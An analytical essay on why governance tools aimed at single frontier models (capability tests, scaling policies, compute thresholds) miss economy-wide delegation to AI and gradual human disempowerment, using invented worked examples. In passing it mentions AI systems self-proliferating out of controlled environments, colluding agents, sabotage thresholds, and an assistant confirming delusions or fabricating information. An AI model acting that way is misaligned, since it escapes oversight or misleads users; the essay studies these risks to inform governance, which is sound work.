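# Why AI governance tools built around single models do not reach economy-wide delegation to AI

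## What are model-level tools, and what kind of risk might escape them?

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and company commitments meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one costs so much that only a few companies do it, and safety work now takes place mainly at those companies. Three tools for governing their models emerged between 2022 and 2024: tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, company policies that tie safeguards to the results of such tests, and legal duties that begin once training has used more than a set amount of computation.

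All three act on one model and the company that built it. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such measures, which depend on what a given model can do, "model-level governance". Much AI policy falls outside the term, including export controls on advanced chips and legal protections for whistleblowers.

Whether it matters that the tools work one model at a time depends on the harm. A threat model is a stated causal path from an AI system to a serious harm. In one familiar threat model, a person with bad intentions asks a model for help with a biological weapon and gets it. This path runs through a single model, so the developer can block it there. In another, many firms and public bodies hand hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers to AI systems. Every system does what its owner asked, but after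 some years people have little influence over how the economy runs. Economy-wide delegation is this transfer of work and decisions from people to AI systems across many organisations. There is no faulty model or culprit here, so it is hard to say how a test or law about single models would prevent the harm.

### Three tools that act on one model

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a task, usually one that would enable serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Evaluators give the model these tasks, most often before its release, along with whatever prompts and software bring out its best performance. Bringing out that performance is called elicitation, and when it is weak, a capable model looks harmless. The evaluation ends with a score or an expert judgement, which has no effect until somebody acts on it.

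In a scaling policy, a developer sets one or more capability thresholds (some authors call them tripwires) and commits to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, once evaluations show that a model has reached one. The safeguards include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), limits on who may use it, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar frameworks. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it.

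Under a compute threshold, legal duties apply when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. No test is needed to tell whether a model is above the threshold. Training compute serves as a proxy for ability, on the assumption that compute and data largely determine what a model can do.

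Goemans and colleagues think this assumption is weakening. Users can get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, building software around it, or connecting it to data that its developer never had. Developers may therefore miss dangerous abilities when they test before release. More thorough testing would ease this problem. Delegation raises a different problem, because every system involved may perform exactly as its testers expected.

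The paper comes closest to addressing delegation when it discusses diffusion effects. These are the combined results of wide deployment, and the paper says nobody can predict them by studying one model. Its examples are monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same model and inherit its subtle flaws, and cascading failures among AI agents in linked systems such as financial markets. It does not include a general loss of human influence among these examples. The paper recommends keeping model-level governance and adding further layers alongside it.

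### Structural risk and the one-actor test

The idea that a technology can do great harm even when it works properly and its users mean well is older than the three tools. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that analysts kept sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where people put a system to bad ends, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. (Dafoe also co-wrote the 2026 paper on model-level governance.) Both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The usual remedies then aim at the same link: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

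Their counterexample is the European railway network of 1914. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but they changed the situation in which governments had to decide. AI might change nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system in combat.

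Structural risk, in the sense used in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, and that would remain largely unchanged if any one actor behaved differently. They suppose that in many situations one agent could change course and the danger would stay about as high. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents suppose instead that the danger would fall considerably if one malicious person had different motives or access, or if one careless engineer had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

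The claim is a starting assumption about what holds "in many situations", so anyone who applies it to a new case has to show that the case is one of them. One way to do this is the one-actor test, which is to ask whether the risk would fall much if a single actor changed its behaviour.

Whether a risk counts as a one-actor problem or a structural one depends on how one describes it. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person whom its sensors had detected in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than its competitors, and because a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. If the team had chosen differently, the victim would have lived, but the next team would have faced the same pressure to trade safety for a smooth ride.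 This death therefore counts as a one-actor problem, while crashes of that kind look structural.

The test is informative only when applied to actors inside the competitive situation, such as a firm, a developer or a user. A parliament is arguably a single actor too, and it can change the risk a great deal by passing a law for every firm in a market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts for domestic remedies, and they find the international case harder because no legitimate authority stands above states.

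Writers on structural risk disagree about how firm the category is. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a co-author, treats structure as a perspective on risks and warns against using it as a fixed category. Accidents and misuse can have structural causes too, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much a given risk owes to incentives. In the comments, one of the two went further and wrote that malice, incompetence and incentives usually mix, and that sorting risks by whichever dominates mostly adds confusion. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps the category and subdivides it, with a separate class for harmful feedback loops.

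This dispute matters little for delegation, because the one-actor test is a matter of degree and does not need a sharp border. The post lists, among risks with structural causes, stories in which competent actors without bad intent hand control to AI systems step by step because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily.

### The economic argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned stories like these into an extended argument. Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. The economic part of the argument is the most relevant to delegation.

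The paper's argument begins with why economies serve people, to the extent that they do. Consumer spending amounts to about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Payments for labour amount to about 60%, a share that has held steady for over a century. People therefore influence the economy as both workers and consumers. Some of this influence is explicit, as when they strike, boycott, or refuse to work in certain industries. More of it is implicit. Firms cannot produce without workers or sell without customers, so they have to attend to both whether or not they care about them. According to the paper, this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

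If AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, a firm that keeps strict human oversight will lose ground to competitors that give the systems real authority. Firms also have other reasons to delegate. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that have few equivalents for AI. And once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in the human skill, which makes them more dependent on AI later. In this account, firms can reduce human influence without intending to, just by trying to stay in business.

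As firms rely less on human labour and judgement, strikes lose force because employers have a substitute. Wages make up a smaller share of national income, so households account for a smaller share of spending. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results, one milder than the other. In relative disempowerment, people may live well through capital ownership or redistribution, but they have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities in an economy that looks rich on paper. They doubt that the state would reliably correct this, because governments face similar pressures and a population that lives on state transfers has lost one of its means of influencing the state. They also propose ways to measure and resist the process.

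This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has observed the outcome. According to the January 2025 paper that makes the argument, people had delegated only a few choices to automated systems, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and human decisions still guided most economic activity. Evidence of more delegation would not settle the matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly holds that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Neither dependence on AI nor a handover that people can reverse meets that standard.

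Studies of individual users have not closed the gap between model-level tools and economy-wide risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, but its link to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is only conditional. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. It is not yet known whether the output of such teams will drift away from what people value, or whether the teams would win anyway because they are more efficient. If both happen, important work could drift with them.

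Jedlička (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised, resisted and changed the course of technology. He expects mobilisation, countermobilisation and perhaps major conflict, and therefore thinks the scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that people might notice what is happening and still fail to coordinate, since firms that profit from delegation can use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion.

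Jedlička's point seems right as a criticism of a forecast, since a smooth decline with no backlash would be historically odd. It is a weaker objection to the claim about incentives, which is about what each firm has reason to do as long as nobody changes the rules. If a backlash does come, the people behind it will need a rule to demand and an agency that can enforce it, so someone will still have to work out what a workable rule would apply to.

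### What a tool needs before it can act on a risk

A policy handle is a point where a rule can apply because there is something to measure, someone the rule binds, and an action that lowers the risk. The full definition has five requirements.

1. A unit to regulate. The rule has to be about something that an official or a manager can point to, such as a model, a firm or a type of decision.
2. An indicator. Someone has to be able to measure the unit in a way that tracks the risk.
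3. A trigger level. There has to be a value of the indicator at which something happens, and enough agreement on that value for it to hold under pressure.
4. Someone whom the rule binds. A person or organisation has to carry the duty and face consequences for ignoring it.
5. A response that lowers the risk. What the bound party then does has to make the harm less likely or less severe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar list of requirements for collective norms on AI: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing those who cross them. They left implicit that the required behaviour has to work. That may be safe to leave out for norms among many parties, since the point of such norms is to have everyone act together, but it is the requirement most in doubt for a rule that binds one developer.

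The weapon threat model meets all five conditions fairly easily. The unit is the model, the indicator is its score on a capability evaluation, and the trigger is a capability threshold. The developer is bound by its own policy or by law, and if it withholds or safeguards the model, the would-be attacker loses the model's help. People dispute how good the tests are, but all five elements are present. A tool needs all five to work, because even perfect measurement doesn't reduce the risk if the response changes nothing.

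### Invented example: a thousand firms

Both the firms and the numbers here are made up. An economy has 1,000 firms. A firm that delegates its decisions to AI gains 10. By doing so it also causes a loss of 30, which falls evenly on all 1,000 firms, itself included. Its own share of the loss it causes is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.03. Delegating therefore leaves it 9.97 better off than holding back, and this is true whatever the other firms do:

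| Result for one firm | The other 999 hold back | The other 999 delegate |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −29.97 |
| It delegates | +9.97 | −20 |

So all the firms delegate. Together they gain 10,000 and lose 30,000, which leaves each firm 20 worse off than if nobody had delegated. Every manager can foresee this, but that doesn't change the outcome. If one conscientious firm holds back, it gives up its gain of 10 and reduces the total loss by only 0.1%, from 30,000 to 29,970, so the risk fails the one-actor test. None of this requires an AI system to malfunction, and every system could have passed every evaluation.

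*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives the same pattern from an economic model in which firms in a sector choose how many tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm *s*, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the sector's products by *ℓ*, because the displaced worker has less to spend. With *N* identical firms sharing revenue equally, the firm that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N* of that spending. It therefore automates whenever *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, but automation benefits the firms as a group only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. If there are no integration costs, firms automate either every task or none. With *s* = 10, *ℓ* = 30, *N* = 1,000 and one task per firm, the model reproduces the table above, in which every firm automates and the firms together end up 20,000 worse off than if none had.

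The outcome depends heavily on the number of firms. With the same gain and loss but only two firms, each would bear 15 of the 30 it causes, more than its gain of 10, so neither would delegate. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it delegates only as much as it should. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show why talks between firms do not help. Each firm profits from automating whether or not the others do, so it has a reason to break any promise of restraint, and only a binding agreement would hold.

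The harm in the economic model is lost consumer demand, not lost human influence. If anything, lost influence would make the problem worse, because it would fall largely on people outside the firms, and each firm would bear a loss even smaller than 0.03. The loss of 30 in the invented example is also an assumption, not evidence that delegation is harmful. If each firm's delegation cost the economy 5 instead, delegation by all firms would yield 10,000 against a loss of 5,000, and there would be no reason to stop it. Similarly, in the economic model, firms automate too little if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. The example shows only that if delegation is harmful in this way, neither the self-interest of firms nor the good behaviour of one of them will stop it.

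### Invented example: one developer withholds its model

The second set of numbers is also made up. A developer with 30% of the market for AI models decides, or learns from a regulator, that its model contributes to harmful delegation, and withholds it. Ninety percent of its users switch to rival developers and keep delegating as before, while the other 10% go back to human decision-making. If all users delegate about equally, total delegation falls by 10% of 30%, or 3%.

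If only one model in the world could help someone build a certain weapon, its developer could remove all of that help by withholding the model. The developer's action is the same in both cases, but here the user has no other model to turn to.

In general, delegation falls by the developer's market share multiplied by the fraction of its users who do not switch. The 90% switching rate is not based on any measurement, and the result is sensitive to it. At 50% switching, delegation would fall by 15%. If no users switched, it would fall by 30%, the most it could fall, because a developer cannot withhold more than its own share of the market.

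The best available data on how readily customers switch models are mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers call many companies' models through one connection. Popular apps used several models side by side, which suggests that a replacement is often already in place. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor dropped while use of rival models showed no obvious change, so customers seem to be attached to particular companies' models. Fradkin studied the arrival of new models, and customers might respond differently when a model disappears. His data also come disproportionately from programming and role-play apps, so they are weak evidence of how a bank or a ministry would respond.

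Two new models did become unavailable in June 2026. According to *Grounded*, a newsletter article on the episode, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic could not reliably separate those users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and an error message directed Fable 5's users to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. The episode doesn't show how many users went to competitors, but it does show a kind of substitution that the invented example leaves out. When a developer withholds one model, many of its users can switch to another model from the same developer.

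The weapon case has its own weakness, because it depends entirely on only one model being able to give an attacker the help. Goemans and colleagues note that model-level governance largely relies on guarded commercial models keeping a lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are harder to fit with safeguards. That lead can shrink without any new frontier model. For example, a technique that spends more computation on each answer let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Once a second model can give an attacker the same help, withholding the first removes only part of that help, and the developer has to ask whether attackers would switch models, the same question that arises for users who delegate to AI.

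## Can testing a model show how much an economy will delegate to it?

Developers need to know what a model can do before they can sensibly decide whether to withhold it. Scaling policies therefore depend on capability evaluations, and developers already have procedures for responding to bad results. These tests also give a rough idea of which jobs a model could take over. But how many decisions firms and public bodies will actually hand over to it depends largely on factors outside the model.

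### From a feared harm to a test score

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the founding statement of this kind of testing. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and universities and research institutes. They proposed capability evaluations to test whether a model has the abilities needed to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to test whether it tends to use them harmfully. Extreme harm meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. One example of such disruption was the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, so they were concerned about the loss of human influence, but through routes other than economy-wide delegation.

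Evaluators begin with a threat model and work out what an AI model would need to be able to do to carry out the threat. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (escaping from a controlled environment and running further copies of itself elsewhere).

The evaluators then need tasks whose results they can check. To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind used a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. ARC Evals, a testing group at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that scores start to rise well before a model becomes dangerous.

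Elicitation is never complete. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers therefore increasingly ask only what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time.

The resulting score measures one model on one set of tasks, with whatever prompts and tools the evaluators gave it. To judge risk from such a score, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. Under this assumption, evaluators do not have to predict what people will do. That is reasonable for weapons, since a single attacker may be enough, but the extent of delegation depends on what many people choose to do. One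 firm that hands its purchasing to an AI system barely reduces human influence over the economy, and evaluators cannot simply assume that all the other firms will follow.

There is no settled method for turning a model's test scores into an estimate of risk, even for weapons and cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which method is the best available, although developers are supposed to use the best available one under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a major accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each a probability. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. The paper concentrates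 on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some cases of losing control of an AI system, and it excludes the displacement of workers.

### The same score can lead to very different amounts of delegation

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit. They left structural risks out of scope because, they argued, such risks depend heavily on factors outside the model, so evaluating the model reveals less about them.

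A fictional insurer shows how much those external factors can matter. A person costs 20 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong. An AI system costs 1 per claim and gets 5% wrong, as a capability test has correctly measured. Each wrong decision costs the insurer another 200. The expected cost per claim is 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 24 with a person and 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11 with the AI system, so the insurer delegates. Each row of the table below changes one circumstance of this case and leaves the test result at 5%.

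| Circumstance | Cost with a person | Cost with AI | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 24 | 11 | Delegates |
| Liability: each wrong decision costs 1,000 | 40 | 51 | Keeps the person |
| Law: a person must check every claim, which costs 15 and brings errors down to 2% | 24 | 20 | Lets AI prepare the decision and a person make it |
| Trust: the manager believes that the AI system gets 15% wrong | 24 | 31 | Keeps the person |
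| Integration: connecting the system costs 100,000, spread over 5,000 claims | 24 | 31 | Keeps the person |

If the insurer handled 50,000 claims instead of 5,000, integration would add only 2 to the cost of each, and the insurer would delegate after all. So a large firm and a small one can read the same evaluation and make opposite choices. Competition also matters, though it isn't part of this calculation. An insurer without rivals might keep paying 24 per claim out of habit, but it can't do so for long once a rival pays 11.

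The test supplied one of the numbers in this calculation, but in practice it would be less useful. The insurer needs the error rate on its own claims, with its own staff and software, while a capability test measures the error rate on the evaluators' tasks. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, including that metrics have to apply to real-world performance. Better metrics would help the insurer, but they would not show what its competitors, the courts and the legislature will do.

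### Most evaluations stop at the model

Evaluation can in principle cover more than what a model can do. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as its example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human-interaction layer, they study whether people who use the system come to believe those statements, and at the systemic layer, whether its wide use damages public knowledge or trust in the media. Evaluators applying the same scheme to bank lending would examine whether a model can assess a loan application, whether loan officers ever overrule it, and what happens to credit once most banks rely on it.

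Weidinger and colleagues then collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, gave the share that fell into each layer:

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts | 85.6% |
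| Human interaction | People using the system | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | 5.3% |

These shares are based on publication counts, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large study of the labour market. They also exclude automation research outside generative AI, some of which would be relevant to delegation. Still, the imbalance is so large that a few misclassified studies would make little difference.

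A later review supports the earlier finding but does not show whether the balance has shifted. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the technical documents of leading models, and classified more than 200 evaluations. Most again tested the model in isolation, although studies of people and of wider effects were more common for socioeconomic harms and harms to human autonomy. But this was largely the same Google DeepMind team using the same three layers, and their collection ended on 15 December 2023, only two months after the first. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, wrote that capability evaluations have limited power to predict risk, but they still relied on the 2023 review for the claim that broader evaluations are rare.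 The percentages are best read as describing the field in 2023.

The imbalance is partly due to who does the testing. Developers publish capability tests when they announce a model, and automated benchmarks are the method AI practitioners know best. Weidinger and Isaac consider developers well placed to test capabilities, but they look to public stakeholders outside the companies to assess effects on society and the economy. Developers can also test a model's capabilities before release, whereas Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that its systemic effects may remain unknown until people are using it. Until then, evaluators have only forecasts and experience with comparable technologies to rely on.

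### Some effects do not show up in any single model

The diffusion effects that Goemans and colleagues describe, monoculture and cascading failures, belong to the systemic layer. Testing each system separately does not detect monoculture. In another fictional example, ten employers use AI to screen applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in ten. Evaluating each system would give a 10% error rate in both cases, because the evaluation does not measure how many employers in the market bought the same product.

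A cascading failure is harder to calculate because it depends on how systems react to each other. For example, one trading agent sells, and others sell because the price has fallen. The losses grow even though each agent follows a rule that looked sensible when its developer tested it alone.

Goemans and colleagues consider it difficult to establish a baseline for how large diffusion effects are today, before trying to forecast them. By contrast, they think forecasting is promising for the gains a model makes when it computes for longer on each answer, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships there. They suggest that developers who want to understand diffusion effects may need to work with social scientists, economists and platform companies.

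Gandhi and colleagues had a similar problem with their proposal to measure how vulnerable a society is to AI-related harm and how well it could cope and adapt. When they tried a prototype on Australia, they found plenty of indicators but could not easily tell whether the results were good enough, because they had neither a defined ideal state nor comparable scores for other countries. The prototype also covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, so even an assessment that looks at society as well as the model can leave out delegation.

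### Do capability tests at least give early warning?

The best argument for relying on evaluations anyway is that a model must be able to do a task before it is useful to delegate that task to it. A firm cannot profitably hand its purchasing to a system that can't do the job, for example. On this argument, evaluators who track what models can do will know which kinds of delegation are becoming possible, and governments will have some time to prepare.

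Shevlane and colleagues included early warning in their scheme, but for dangers other than delegation. Before training a large model, a developer would test smaller ones to try to forecast the large one's results, then test again at intervals during training. The insurer example shows how such a warning could matter for delegation. If a wrong decision costs 700, a claim costs 34 with a person and 36 with an AI system that errs 5% of the time. If the error rate falls to 4%, the cost with AI falls to 29. Every insurer in that position would then have a reason to delegate at about the same time, and someone who had followed the error rate could have predicted this.

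Goemans and colleagues argue that tests before release miss what users later get out of a model. They consider a related objection, that the underlying model still limits what users can achieve with clever software. They concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One was Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, which became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They reply that as widely accessible models become more capable, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the highest performance remains at the frontier. The same reply applies to delegation, perhaps with more force. A firm that wants to automate its invoices does not need the best model, and the one that makes automation worthwhile may be a cheap model that nobody regards as frontier.

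The argument is partly right. If models did badly at most kinds of office work, even with good software around them, that would be strong evidence against large-scale competent delegation in the near future. But dangerous-capability evaluations are a poor source of this evidence. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off their list of dangerous capabilities, and these are among the abilities that an insurer pays for. Long-horizon planning is on the list and matters for both dangerous capabilities and office work. Evidence about the other abilities would have to come from tests of ordinary work.

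A model's ability also limits delegation less reliably than it seems to. Organisations sometimes give important tasks to systems that perform them badly, because a vendor promised too much or because nobody checked. Shevlane and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of risk and also leave it out of scope. Anyone who watches only capability scores will miss this kind of delegation.

High scores are the larger difficulty, because they show that a model could do a job but not when firms will let it. The AI system has the same 5% error rate in every case in the table above, yet it takes over claims completely in one, prepares them for a person in another and gets no work in the remaining three. Low scores are therefore better evidence about delegation, but even they are weak evidence about the next model, since some abilities appear only when developers train at a larger scale. A government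 can use evaluations to decide when to start watching a sector closely, but it will need other ways to find out what the firms in that sector are doing.

### What multi-agent tests could add

Ordinary evaluations examine one model at a time, so an obvious remedy is to test several together. Goemans and colleagues call for better multi-agent evaluations because agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude in ways that no test of an isolated model will reveal. Evaluators might put a number of purchasing and sales agents into a simulated market, give each its own instructions, and record what happens to prices and supplies. A developer could learn from this that agents which behave well alone cause a shortage when they trade with each other.

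That would help with cascading failures, but it would not measure delegation, because whoever designs the simulation decides how many agents take part and how much authority they have. Evaluators could vary the amount of delegation by running the same market with agents making 10%, 50% and 90% of the decisions. If losses rose slowly up to some point and then jumped, regulators would have a first idea of where a trigger level might lie. How well the result applied to a real market would depend on how closely the simulation resembled one, and Shevlane and colleagues doubt that developers can fully anticipate a complex deployment environment. This is partly why they recommend monitoring models after release.

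### What 1.5 million conversations show

Another approach is to study what people already hand over to AI, rather than run simulations. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. This is a very large evaluation at the human-interaction layer.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild,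 moderate or severe. On conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating for a case that people rated severe still counts as agreement.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. There were signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted in a way that did not fit their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it afterwards. The researchers think these two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may not come back and tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was present in about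 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

The conversations closest to delegation are those in which users handed over decisions or actions that involve their values. Claude typically wrote a complete script, most often for a personal relationship and less often for a professional matter such as a job application. Users usually asked for this, and few objected. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, and their proportion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain the rise.

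This is at best indirect evidence about economy-wide delegation. The data come from a consumer chat service, and the first filter removes much of the technical work that a firm would be likely to automate. A company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers would not appear in the data. The definition of disempowerment also excludes losing a skill, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge it or to act on their values. Someone can count as fully empowered while the world around them develops against their wishes, so in principle everyone in an economy that people no longer influence could count as fully empowered. The researchers describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. The low rates they found are therefore no evidence against that scenario, and the apparent increase is only weak evidence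 for it.

They could also analyse only single transcripts, and some effects take longer to appear. Current evaluations can detect a toxic or biased answer, but according to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* they miss subtler harms that emerge through sustained interaction. Someone who lets an assistant draft one difficult email has given up very little. After two years of doing so they may have given up more, and no single conversation would show it.

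A developer can still act on the study's result. Anthropic could train Claude to ask users what they want to say before it writes a message for them, and some users would be better off. The ratings suggest that others would be less satisfied, and they could take their requests to a competitor whose assistant simply writes the text.

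## Why do company scaling policies leave delegation out?

In a scaling policy, a developer commits in advance to how it will respond to a worrying test result. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls this an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development until it does. Deciding early gives the developer time to build expensive safeguards, and models without the dangerous capability can go ahead in the meantime.

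Karnofsky knew of no major effort to set such thresholds for abilities other than making chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer systems, persuading people, and acting autonomously. An if-then commitment could in principle include a threshold for economy-wide delegation, but it would be hard to decide what the test would measure and what the developer would do about the result.

### A weapons threshold, step by step

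OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. Specialists wrote tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. The tests cover sensitive knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process, and tool use, such as ordering materials online.

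The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must protect the model's weights to a set standard and have strong enough safeguards against misuse before release. These safeguards can include refusals, limits on access, and monitoring that catches offenders early. The committee recommends release or asks for more safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

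Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with a basic technical background. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

A threshold can lead a developer to interrupt work on a valuable product. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported later that month that many research workloads related to Astra or to cyber capabilities remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed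 that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

### What the policies have covered since 2023

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, which Karnofsky quotes, applied to a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

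Karnofsky notes that the companies published their early thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He doesn't blame them, because thorough research could have taken years, and models might have become dangerous in the meantime.

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, lists four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers systems that automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. None of the four mentions employment, wages or people's influence over the economy. Anthropic says it addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on societal impacts.

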